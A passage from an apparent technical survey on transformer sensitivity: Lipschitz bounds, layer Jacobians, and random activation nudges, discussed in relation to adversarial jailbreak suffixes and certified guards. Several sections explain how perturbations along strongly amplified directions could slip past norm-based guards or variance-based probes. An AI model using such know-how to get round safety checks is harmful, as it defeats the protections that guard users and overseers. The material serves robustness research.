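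Three one-number tokens, 0, 100 and −100, show the effect when the score of two tokens is their product. The first token's output is the average of all three, which is 0. Raising that token to 0.01 changes its scores to about 0, 1 and −1, so its attention weights are 67% on the 100 and 9% on the −100. Its output rises to 57.5, a gain of 5,750. If the other two tokens were ten times larger, at 1,000 and −1,000, a change of 0.001 would move the output to 575, a gain of 575,000, which is a hundred times larger.

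The gain of self-attention is unbounded because the size of the tokens enters twice, first when the scores multiply two tokens and again when the weights multiply the values. Softmax is not the cause. Nair (2025) proved in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that the attention weights move at most half as far as the scores, and that no smaller constant holds. Many earlier papers had used a constant of 1, and one had used 1/4. Softmax comes closest to the limit when two scores tie and their tokens share nearly all the weight.

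### Bounds for inputs of limited size

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a real model's input space is finite, so its input vectors have a maximum length. Normalisation gives a more useful limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, RMSNorm sets each vector's length to $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ before learned weights rescale its entries.

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, assume that no token vector is longer than some radius $R$. For a head in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, they proved that

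$$\text{Lip} \le \sqrt3\,\lVert V\rVert\sqrt{\lVert A\rVert^2R^4(n+1)+n}\,,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a fixed radius, this is at most a constant times $\sqrt n$. The constant can be large. In pretrained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, Castin and colleagues estimated a quantity that cannot exceed $\lVert A\rVert R^2$ and found values of roughly 100 to 1,000. With $\lVert A\rVert R^2 = 100$, the bound for one head is about 1,700 times $\lVert V\rVert$ at 100 tokens and 17,000 times $\lVert V\rVert$ at 10,000 tokens.

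The dependence on $n$ comes from summing the perturbation over all positions. If we instead measure a perturbation by its length at the most affected token, the derivative above gives a bound of $\lVert V\rVert(1+2\lVert A\rVert R^2)$, which does not depend on $n$. This measure is more relevant to jailbreaks, because the model predicts the first token of its answer from the last position alone. The bound is still $201\lVert V\rVert$ when $\lVert A\rVert R^2 = 100$.

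Both bounds start from the normalised vectors, so they leave out the gain of the normalisation step. Luo and colleagues show that, for LayerNorm, this gain grows without limit as the standard deviation of the vector's entries approaches zero.

### Measured growth with prompt length

Castin and colleagues tested how close real text comes to the worst case. They cut *Alice in Wonderland* and a set of news articles into pieces of 2 to 100 tokens, ran the pieces through BERT and GPT-2, and estimated the local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers. In BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens.

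They then constructed inputs designed to be sensitive, in which all the token vectors were identical except one. On these inputs the constant grew as $\sqrt n$, the fastest rate the theory allows. For BERT, the constructed vectors were about as long as those from real text, but for the random GPT-2 they had to be three to four times as long to get this growth. The researchers built the vectors directly, so there may be no text that produces them.

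If these rates continued, lengthening a prompt from 100 to 10,000 tokens would multiply the constant by $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ on ordinary text and by $\sqrt{100} = 10$ on the constructed inputs. The experiments stopped at 100 tokens, so this is a long extrapolation. Pretrained GPT-2, the closest of these models to a chat model, did not follow the $n^{1/4}$ pattern. Its constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because its normalised vectors were longer in longer prompts. This does not contradict the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed, but it casts doubt on applying the $n^{1/4}$ rate to current models.

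### Attention is most sensitive near a tie

The bound of Castin and colleagues depends on the size of the inputs and weights but not on where the attention goes. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a local bound that includes the attention pattern:

$$\lVert J\rVert \le \lVert V\rVert\Big(\lVert P\rVert + 2\,\lVert X\rVert^2\lVert A\rVert\,\max_i\lVert M_i\rVert\Big).$$

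Here $J$ is the head's Jacobian, $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, and $M_i$ is the Jacobian of softmax at position $i$. $\lVert P\rVert$ limits how much attention can enlarge a perturbation by copying it, and $\lVert M_i\rVert$ measures how strongly the weights respond to changes in the attention scores. The table gives both for 100 tokens that can all attend to one another.

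| Attention pattern | Copying, $\lVert P\rVert$ | Movement of weights, $\max_i\lVert M_i\rVert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every position attends evenly to all tokens | 1 | 0.01 |
| Every position attends to a different single token | 1 | 0 |
| Every position splits its attention between the same two tokens | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| Every position attends to the same single token | 10 | 0 |

A position's attention weights change most easily when two tokens split its attention equally. $\lVert M_i\rVert$ is 0.5 for an equal split and 0.18 for a 90/10 split. A suffix that works by drawing attention away from the request should therefore have the most effect where the two have nearly equal scores. Fully concentrated attention prevents this shift in attention, but if many positions concentrate on the same token, a perturbation to that token spreads to all of them.

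Because the formula uses the most sensitive position, one near-tie anywhere in the prompt can make the bound large. The term $\lVert X\rVert^2$ can also grow in proportion to $n$, which is faster than $\sqrt n$. The bound was still tighter than earlier ones in every head and layer of ViT-L, a large image transformer, when tested with 196 tokens per image. Yudin and colleagues did not test it on language models, whose prompts can be far longer.

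### Multiplying the bounds over depth

The simplest way to bound a whole model is to add the bounds of each layer's heads, add 1 to each block's bound for the residual connection, and multiply the results over depth. If each layer can enlarge a perturbation by at most a factor of 1.5, the bound for 32 layers is $1.5^{32}$, or about 430,000. Even a block with a Lipschitz constant of 1 doubles the bound when its output is added to the residual stream, because the block might return an exact copy of its input. With two such blocks per layer, the bound for 32 layers is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

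These products overstate the real gain because different layers stretch different directions, as in the two-layer example. A global bound also uses the worst possible input for each layer separately, and there may be no single prompt that produces the worst input for all of them. Virmaux and Scaman showed that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for plain networks, which makes it impractical for large ones. A large bound therefore leaves open whether a model is fragile.

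### Redesigned attention

Some researchers have changed the architecture to get smaller bounds. Kim and colleagues proposed *L2 attention*, which computes a score from the squared distance between two tokens instead of their product:

$$s_{ij} = -\frac{\lVert W^\top x_i - W^\top x_j\rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

L2 attention uses the same matrix $W$ for queries and keys, each of which has $d_k$ entries, and the head needs one additional matrix multiplication. Its Lipschitz constant is then finite however large the input values are. But the bound grows with the number of tokens $n$ as $\sqrt n\log n$, and by the exact formula it increases about 23-fold between 100 and 10,000 tokens.

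LipsFormer, a 2023 design by Qi and colleagues, changes more of the transformer. As Luo and colleagues describe it, LipsFormer computes attention scores from normalised queries and keys, replaces LayerNorm with a step that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, and multiplies each block's output by a learned factor that starts between 0.1 and 0.2. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the factor stays at 0.1, 64 blocks give a bound of $1.1^{64}$, or about 450, instead of $2^{64}$. But training can change the factor, and the bound for LipsFormer's attention grows as $n^2$.

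*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs a transformer whose output at a token is 1-Lipschitz in that token's own vector while the rest of the prompt stays fixed. When the rest of the prompt changes, the guarantee is weaker, with a constant that depends on the range of allowed inputs. The weaker guarantee applies to a suffix, because a suffix leaves the request's tokens unchanged and changes the context around the last position.

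### What tighter bounds cost

A good architecture is not enough if the weights can grow during training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* describes transformers whose weight matrices stay below a chosen size after every training step. The researchers also removed normalisation and replaced the usual residual sum with a weighted average. In a network of $N$ residual blocks, each block computes

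$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x+\frac1N\,\text{block}(x),$$

which is 1-Lipschitz whenever the block is. They trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text and measured how often each predicted the next token correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Weight limit of 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Weight limit of 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| LipsFormer | $10^{130}$ | 30.1% |
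| Weight limit of 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |

The only model with a small bound was just over half as accurate as the ordinary model. The model that matched the ordinary one needed four times as much training text. Once the weight limit exceeds 1, the blocks are no longer 1-Lipschitz, so their bounds multiply with depth again.

The model seems to operate far from this worst case, since its largest activation entry over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Small models do better. A three-layer transformer with a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with a lower error than a published baseline, although that baseline may not have been well tuned.

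The evidence that tighter bounds make models more robust comes from image classifiers. In the same work, the researchers compared two simple classifiers, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. Fooling the one with the bound of 15.2 took larger perturbations. The researchers did not report attacks on their language models.

Yudin and colleagues tested a milder method that adds a penalty during training when attention weights change too easily. They attacked an image transformer on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, using projected gradient descent, which searches for a harmful change to the pixels in several steps. With changes of up to 4/255 of the pixel range, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.1% to 88.8%. A weaker version raised accuracy under attack to 15.5% without lowering accuracy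 on unaltered images. Against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, the first version raised accuracy only from 2.1% to 3.6%, even though the pixel changes were half as large.

These gains are real but small, and they are not a defence. The gentler version also does not work in a chat model without changes, because its penalty becomes infinite for the first few tokens, which have too few earlier tokens to attend to.

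### What a bound can certify about a prompt

A known Lipschitz constant can prove that a prediction will not change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built for this purpose, give the rule. If the highest output score leads the second highest by a margin $m$, no perturbation shorter than

$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change which one is highest. Suppose a chat model is about to begin a refusal, and the first token of the refusal leads every other token by 5. With $L = 10$, the certified radius is 0.35. With $L = 430{,}000$, it is about 0.000008, and with $L = 10^{264}$ it has no practical meaning.

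For text, a certificate covers replacing even one token only if its radius exceeds the distance between the embeddings of two different tokens. Adding a suffix is a further problem because the ordinary distance between two prompts is undefined when their lengths differ.

Brau and colleagues describe one solution, which measures the distance between texts by the number of edits that turn one into the other. Bounding each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to this distance gives a certificate for the number of token edits a prediction can withstand. To protect against a 20-token suffix, the certificate would have to cover 20 edits. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image model, and consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification.

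Even a large certified radius would have two limitations. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a model that wrongly complies with a request can be certified to keep complying. The rule above also covers only one predicted token. A jailbreak can succeed later in the answer, so a guarantee for the whole answer would need a certificate at every step.

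The computation can also go wrong. The usual way to estimate a largest singular value is to multiply repeatedly by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and therefore too large a radius. Brau and colleagues cite a test in which the testers exploited flaws in the code of a published certifier. The program certified 98% of a set of handwritten digits as robust, yet the testers found successful attacks within the certified radius for an even larger share. Castin and colleagues use the same kind of estimate in their measurements, which is fine for studying growth rates but would not be enough for a proof.

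Certifying a guard may be easier than certifying the whole model, because a linear probe at an early layer depends only on the layers before it. If each layer has a Lipschitz bound of 1.5, the bound on total amplification is about 26 after 8 layers, 657 after 16 and 430,000 after 32. With equal margins and equally large probe weights, a probe after layer 8 would have a certified radius about 17,000 times as large as one after layer 32. This favours early detection if the early layers already separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by a comparable margin, which Lipschitz bounds cannot show.

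## Exact layer Jacobians of three trained models

The Jacobian at a real activation describes how a layer changes small perturbations to that one activation. This gives a closer picture of trained layers than a Lipschitz bound, which has to cover every input a model could receive, including inputs that no text produces. Fernando and Guitchounts computed the Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model with 42 layers and 2,560 numbers per token. They ran each model on 1,000 passages from WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. For OLMo, they repeated this with the random starting weights and with weights saved a third of the way through pretraining, to separate the effects of training from those of the architecture.

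### One token at a time

The researchers saved the vector of each passage's last token as it entered each layer. They passed that vector alone through a copy of the layer, as if it were a one-token prompt, and computed the layer's Jacobian. For Llama, the Jacobian is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix for each layer and passage.

This shortcut makes the calculation feasible, but it changes what attention does. A token with nothing else to attend to gives itself 100% of its attention, whatever the scores, so a perturbation cannot change its attention weights or reach it from another position. The token's effect on itself through attention is also too strong. If a head gives the token 10% of its attention in the full passage, that effect is ten times too large in the isolated layer.

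This method leaves out the paths between tokens, which are how an adversarial suffix changes the last token's vector. The Jacobians can therefore describe roughly what later layers do to a perturbation once it has reached the last token, but not how it gets there.

### Growth that eigenvalues miss

Fernando and Guitchounts describe each layer with three main quantities. The *condition number* is the Jacobian's largest singular value divided by its smallest. It is 1 if the layer stretches all directions equally and rises as the stretching becomes more uneven.

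The second quantity depends on eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix rescales without turning, and its *eigenvalue* is the scaling factor. Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, each describing a plane that the matrix rotates and rescales. Each of these directions or planes is a mode, and a mode is *expanding* if its eigenvalue is above 1 in absolute value.

In all three models, about 98% of the eigenvalues form complex pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that trained models route information through rotations, but it is weak evidence of learned structure. A matrix of Llama's size filled with independent random numbers has only about 51 real eigenvalues out of 4,096, so almost 99% of its eigenvalues are complex too.

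Eigenvalues can also mislead about growth. Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 10\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix are 0.5, so it has no expanding modes, and multiplying by it repeatedly shrinks any vector toward zero. But the first multiplication turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. The second gives (10, 0.25), and the vector becomes shorter than it was at the start only after the eighth. One multiplication lengthens vectors in about 94% of all directions.

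This growth is possible because the matrix is *non-normal*. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so it cannot lengthen a perturbation if those values are all below 1. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix are not perpendicular (in this example they coincide), and a perturbation in one direction can come out much larger in another.

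The third quantity, *self-alignment*, measures non-normality in trained layers. It is the overlap between the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and the 64 output directions it maps them to. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix, which is always normal, and would be about 0.016 in Llama if the two sets were unrelated.

### Early, middle and late layers in Llama

Llama's 32 layers fall into three groups. The condition numbers are typical values for individual passages, and the self-alignments are averages over the layers in each group.

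| Layers | Condition number | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Early (0–4) | about $10^6$ | 0.07 |
| Middle (5–19) | $10^2$ to $10^3$ | 0.30 |
| Late (20–31) | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | 0.56 |

A layer can have a condition number of a million without enlarging any perturbation a million times, because the condition number is the ratio of the Jacobian's largest singular value to its smallest. In the trained models, the smallest singular value becomes very small in the early and late layers, while the largest is fairly stable from the middle layers onwards. The high condition numbers in the late layers therefore come mostly from directions in which the layer shrinks perturbations almost to zero.

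In the middle layers, only 17 to 30% of the modes expand. These layers are also non-normal, so they may lengthen perturbations in a much larger share of directions.

Self-alignment rises with depth, from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. A second measure of non-normality, the Henrici departure, is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.998 for the example above. It falls with depth from 0.91 to 0.47. The early layers turn perturbations and also stretch them very unevenly. Fernando and Guitchounts call these layers near-pure rotators, but a pure rotation would leave every length unchanged.

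The late layers look symmetric mainly because of the residual connection. Subtracting the identity matrix from a Jacobian leaves only the layer's own response, and the self-alignment of that response stays below about 0.20 at every depth. But the size of the response relative to the full Jacobian falls from 0.96 to 0.52 with depth, so the identity makes up more of the Jacobian in later layers.

Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, found the same drift towards the identity in models of 12 to 32 layers that they trained themselves. They attribute it to the growth of the residual stream. In their 32-layer model, 14 layers did so little nonlinear computation that replacing any one of them with its best linear approximation raised the prediction loss by 10% or less. The 12-layer model had no such layers.

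A late layer close to the identity has a practical advantage for a guard, because a correction added there should reach the output in roughly its original direction. The early layers would turn much of a correction added there into other directions.

### Before and after training

The table gives average self-alignment for each model. Gemma's early group ends at layer 7 and its middle group at layer 27.

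| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

In the untrained OLMo, the Jacobian of every layer after the first few is close to symmetric, with eigenvalues clustered near 1. This fits the signal-propagation theory, in which later blocks respond less and less to a perturbation. Training made the early, middle and late layers less symmetric, especially the early and middle ones. Part of the rise in symmetry with depth was present before training, so both architecture and training contribute to it. OLMo is the only one of the three models with an untrained version to compare.

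Training also makes layers resemble one another. In *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) computed each layer's Jacobian over full prompts in more than 30 language models, including the effects of tokens on one another. In trained models, different layers tended to stretch similar input directions and map them to similar output directions. Untrained models had no such match, and across the published checkpoints of Pythia 12B, the match strengthened throughout training. Models with a stronger match also scored higher on benchmarks, although this is only a correlation.

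This is compatible with the near-random match that Fernando and Guitchounts found between neighbouring layers, because the two studies compare different things. Aubry and colleagues compare layers' input directions with each other and their output directions with each other, while Fernando and Guitchounts compare one layer's output directions with the next layer's input directions. Layers can share both sets of directions even if the two sets have little in common. The trained OLMo is a partial exception to the near-random match. With the identity removed, the overlap between one layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs reached 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, well above the chance level of 0.016.

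### From 4,096 directions to about seven

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied Llama's Jacobians from layer $\ell$ to the last layer, $P_\ell = J_{31}\cdots J_\ell$, and computed the *effective rank* of the product, which is roughly the number of directions it passes on with appreciable size. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values,

$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}.$$

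Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one is 10 and the other three are 1, the effective rank is 1.2.

The effective rank of Llama's Jacobian was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers, out of 4,096 possible directions. Gemma's fell to 5.9 over its 42 layers. The steepest decline came in the early layers, so a perturbation that enters after them can reach the output along many more directions.

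Small differences in gain compound with depth, so this narrowing can occur even if neighbouring layers don't stretch the same directions. If a perturbation in one direction grows by an average of 20% per layer and an equally large one in another direction stays the same size, the first is about 340 times as large as the second after 32 layers.

Training causes much of the narrowing in OLMo. The full product of its layer Jacobians had an effective rank of about 326 with random weights and about 42 after training. This is a nearly eightfold drop, although the paper describes it as two orders of magnitude.

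The true drop in effective rank may be larger. To save computation, the researchers kept only the 512 largest singular values at each step, so no effective rank in these products could exceed 512. This limit has little effect on a value of 6.7, but it could have lowered the 326 for the untrained OLMo and the 436 for Llama's last layer. Without the limit, the last layer of the untrained OLMo had an effective rank of about 4,006.

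Fernando and Guitchounts go too far in concluding that only about seven of Llama's input directions survive to the end. Effective rank measures the directions' gains relative to one another. If the strongest direction had a gain of 1,000, a direction with a gain of 5 would add almost nothing to the effective rank, yet a perturbation along it would still grow fivefold.

### Removing the non-normality

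The example matrix also shows how non-normality can reduce the number of directions in which perturbations get through. Its singular values are about 10 and 0.025, so its effective rank is almost exactly 1. Replacing the 10 in the corner with 0 leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5, but both singular values become 0.5 and the effective rank rises to 2.

The researchers did the same to every layer of the trained models. The Schur decomposition rewrites any square matrix, in a suitable set of perpendicular directions, with its eigenvalues on the diagonal, zeros below it, and the non-normal part above it. They multiplied the non-normal part by a factor between 0 and 2, left the eigenvalues unchanged, and recomputed the product over all layers.

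| Model | Non-normal part removed | Unchanged | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemma | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Removing the non-normal part raised the effective rank about sixfold in each trained model but made little difference in the untrained OLMo. Scaling the non-normal part up from zero also increased the product's overall gain by several orders of magnitude, so this part both amplifies perturbations and concentrates them in a few directions.

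The pattern of the non-normal entries matters as well as their size. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same total size, Llama's effective rank rose to 216 instead of staying near 7. When they kept the entries but placed them in a random set of directions, Llama's effective rank rose only to 16.5, while OLMo's rose to 305. The narrowing in OLMo therefore also depends on the particular directions learned in training.

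Even without non-normality, Llama's effective rank is 45, about 1% of the possible 4,096, so the eigenvalues and their directions also cause some narrowing. The numbers are approximate, as OLMo's starting value is 55.5 in this experiment but 42 in the earlier calculation. The researchers edited matrices rather than a running model, so the experiment does not show how a model without non-normal layers would answer a prompt.

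### What averaging does to a Jacobian

The condition numbers come from individual passages, but the self-alignments, the eigenvalues and the removal experiment use each layer's Jacobian averaged over the 1,000 passages. The original product probably uses these averages too, since its effective rank for Llama, 6.7, is close to the 7.1 in the removal experiment.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that an average matrix can behave unlike any of the matrices that went into it. Suppose a layer has gains of 10 and 0.1 along two directions for one prompt, and 0.1 and 10 for another. The average has a gain of 5.05 in both directions, which hides that the layer shrinks one direction for each prompt. Averaging can also erase a direction that the layer amplifies for both prompts, as happens if the layer multiplies the second direction by 3 for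 one prompt and by −3 for the other.

Ostrow and colleagues compared the average Jacobian with individual ones in four language models, using 96 texts that included news, code, poems and recipes. For each model, they computed 768 exact Jacobians from the middle layer at one token to the last layer at the next token, so these matrices include paths between tokens. In all four models, the singular values of the average Jacobian were clearly different from those of the individual Jacobians.

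Multiplying average gains across layers adds another error. If a direction has a gain of 4 in each of two layers for half the prompts and 0 for the rest, the average gain is 2 per layer and the product of the averages is 4. The real gain over both layers is 16 for half the prompts and 0 for the rest.

According to Ostrow and colleagues' theory, averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. The few directions that dominate Llama's averaged product therefore probably matter in most Wikipedia passages. A direction that a model amplifies only in unusual prompts, which could include jailbreaks, would mostly average out.

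Other methods also find that a few directions dominate. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) averaged the Jacobian from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B to its last layer over 1,000 prompts, including paths between tokens. The singular values fell rapidly, and a few directions had most of the gain. The researchers warn that the remaining "quiet" directions are not necessarily erased and may matter in particular contexts.

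In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) froze the attention weights and the other nonlinear factors at their values for one prompt, which turns the model into a set of matrices, one for each input token. Together these reproduce the model's output almost exactly. The matrices were approximately of very low rank, and in Llama 3.2 3B their effective dimension fell with depth. But they are valid only for that exact prompt, and Golden notes that they would be very different for a nearby input. They show that a few directions are enough to build a given output, but not how the output changes when the prompt changes.

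The narrowing therefore appears with or without averaging and with or without paths between tokens, but the exact count of seven directions is much less certain.

### Why direction matters more than size

If the effective rank is $r$, the strongest direction accounts for at least $1/r$ of the total squared gain. In a stream with $d$ entries, its gain is therefore at least $\sqrt{d/r}$ times the typical gain of a random direction. For the product of all layers, this minimum is about 25 in Llama, 21 in Gemma and 10 in the trained OLMo, compared with 3.5 in the untrained OLMo.

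In the averaged Llama model, a perturbation along the strongest direction thus ends up at least as long as a typical random perturbation that started 25 times as long. A guard that checks only the length of perturbations could let the first through and block the second.

Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large, consistent effect on later layers can account for an arbitrarily small share of the activations' variance. Methods that look for high-variance directions can therefore miss the ones that later layers amplify most.

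Fernando and Guitchounts tried to predict which of the stream's entries a layer amplifies most. They grouped entries whose values rise and fall together across passages, then looked at entries linked to several groups. In 24 of the trained OLMo's 32 layers, these entries had larger gains than entries within a single group, though the typical difference was only a quarter of a standard deviation. The untrained model showed no effect. In Gemma, the relationship reversed in 13 of 42 layers, so this pattern would not help a guard designer choose directions in a new model.

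An attacker cannot choose directions freely. The direction a model amplifies most may not correspond to any change of words. Jaca and colleagues found that the response to tiny random perturbations was almost exactly proportional to their size, but swapping a word may be too large a change for a Jacobian to describe. Fernando and Guitchounts did not test any adversarial prompts, and their versions of Llama and OLMo had only been pretrained, without the later training that teaches a chat model to refuse. Their measurements therefore do not show whether the directions that turn a refusal into compliance are among the few that these models amplify.

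## Random nudges to activations

Jacobians describe the effects of infinitely small changes. To test a change of known size, researchers add a vector, or *nudge*, to a model's activations and run the remaining layers. Two sets of these experiments have results that seem inconsistent. In one, doubling a nudge doubles its effect on later activations. In the other, a nudge has almost no effect on the output until it reaches a certain size, when the output changes abruptly.

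### What each part of a layer does

Jaca and colleagues worked mainly with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model that has 28 layers and represents each token with 1,536 numbers. They repeated the layer measurements on Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model, and got qualitatively identical results. They computed a separate Jacobian for each part of a layer to find out which parts enlarge a perturbation.

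The feed-forward block in this model has gates. One matrix, $W_{\text{gate}}$, and a smooth nonlinear function turn the input into a set of gate values. A second matrix, $W_{\text{up}}$, produces the numbers that the gates multiply, and a third, $W_{\text{down}}$, converts the products back to the stream's size. The Jacobian is

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = W_{\text{down}}\big[\operatorname{diag}(s)\,W_{\text{up}} + \operatorname{diag}(d)\,W_{\text{gate}}\big],$$

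where $s$ holds the gate values and $d$ says how strongly each product responds to a change in the gate's input. A perturbation therefore acts in two ways: it changes the numbers that pass through the gates, and it changes how far the gates open. The block's largest gain was above 1 at every layer. Its average squared gain for a random direction was above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers, and both rose towards the end of the network.

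Attention also enlarges perturbations. Its largest gain, measured over the whole prompt, was above 1 at every layer and grew roughly as the square root of the prompt's length. Castin and colleagues had found this rate only on specially constructed inputs. Attention entropy stayed between 40 and 80% of its maximum. For 100 tokens, this is like spreading attention evenly over 6 to 40 of them, so a perturbation could still shift the attention weights.

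RMSNorm is the part that restrains growth. It divides perturbations by the root mean square of the token's vector, which shrinks them if this value is above 1 and enlarges them if it is below 1.

The paper's abstract lists residual connections as another stabilising part, but its formulas give them a different role. If $J$ is the Jacobian of a block together with its normalisation step, a perturbation $\delta$ leaves the residual connection with squared length

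$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + \lVert J\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\delta^\top J\delta.$$

The first term carries the original perturbation forward. The last term is positive if the block's response points the same way as the perturbation and negative if it points the opposite way.

Suppose the root mean square of the token's vector is 5 and the feed-forward block doubles any perturbation that reaches it. A perturbation of length 1, at right angles to the token's vector, has length 0.2 when it reaches the block, and the block's response has length 0.4. Adding the response to the original perturbation gives a total length of 1.4 if the two point the same way, 1.08 if they are perpendicular and 0.6 if they point in opposite directions. A layer can therefore shrink a perturbation even if its blocks have gains above 1.

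Opposing responses do occur in trained models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two additions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. A similarity below −0.1 would be extremely rare between unrelated vectors with as many dimensions as Llama's. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and developed during pretraining.

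When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The layer Jacobians showed that the next layer cancels perturbations one-for-one in one set of directions and reinforces them in a smaller set.

### A tiny nudge through the layers

Jaca and colleagues also followed nudges through complete layers. They added random vectors to the embeddings, usually with a length of 0.00035 or 0.0004. Even if the nudge falls entirely on one token, each of that token's 1,536 numbers changes by only about 0.00001.

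The perturbation grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size in the middle layers, and shrank in the last ones. The researchers suggest that the model mixes information from the context in the middle layers and settles on a next token in the last ones, but they did not test this explanation. These sizes are absolute, so if the residual stream's norm grows with depth, as it does in other models, the perturbation is already shrinking relative to it in the middle layers.

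A random nudge grows mostly in the first few layers, so the perturbation would be about as large at a guard in the middle of the network as at a guard several layers later.

In the flat stretch, the size of the perturbation was proportional to its starting size raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007. Doubling the nudge therefore almost exactly doubled the perturbation, multiplying it by 1.99. The rule failed only for the smallest nudges, because the model ran in a 16-bit number format. Between 0.5 and 1, that format can represent only steps of about 0.0005, so rounding error hid anything smaller.

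### Identical text until one token changes

The researchers compared answers generated with and without a nudge, always choosing the most probable next token to remove chance. In about 90% of pairs, the two answers were identical at first, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank during this period. Then one token differed, and the answers quickly diverged.

A token changes when a perturbation reverses the order of the two highest scores. A shift of 0.001 in the scores can change the choice if the top token leads by 0.0005, but not if it leads by 2. A model writing a long answer makes hundreds of these choices, so at least one may be close enough for a small perturbation to change it. After that, the runs with and without the perturbation continue from different texts, which is a much larger difference than the original nudge.

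Jaca and colleagues tested how a nudge to the prompt reaches later tokens by limiting attention to a window of recent tokens. When each token could attend only to itself, the answers with and without the nudge never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they stayed identical because the nudged prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. With large windows, they diverged, but later than with very small ones. The perturbation therefore persists through attention to the prompt.

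The experiments show that a tiny change can redirect a long answer, which the researchers describe as chaos. The separation came in jumps, so exponential curves generally fitted it poorly, and the experiments do not establish a steady rate of exponential growth.

### Flat regions with sharp edges

The second set of experiments uses much larger nudges and usually measures the output for a single next token. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took activations from near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last token of ten-token texts. They rotated each activation towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed.

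The probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. This flat region, or *activation plateau*, did not appear when the rotation started from random vectors instead of real activations.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved between pairs of real activations instead. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For two prompts with last-token activations $A$ and $B$ after the first layer, they replaced $A$ with

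$$A + \alpha(B-A)$$

for 50 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the activations after the last layer moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word instead of "very". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. For a pair ending in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first pair lies in two separate *stable regions* and the second pair in one. They illustrated this contrast with only three pairs of each kind, and it was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

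The evidence for sharp edges is broader. One study used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and found that the jump in output was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training. In models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly steady rate, so the stable regions are learned during training. Gemma was an exception, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

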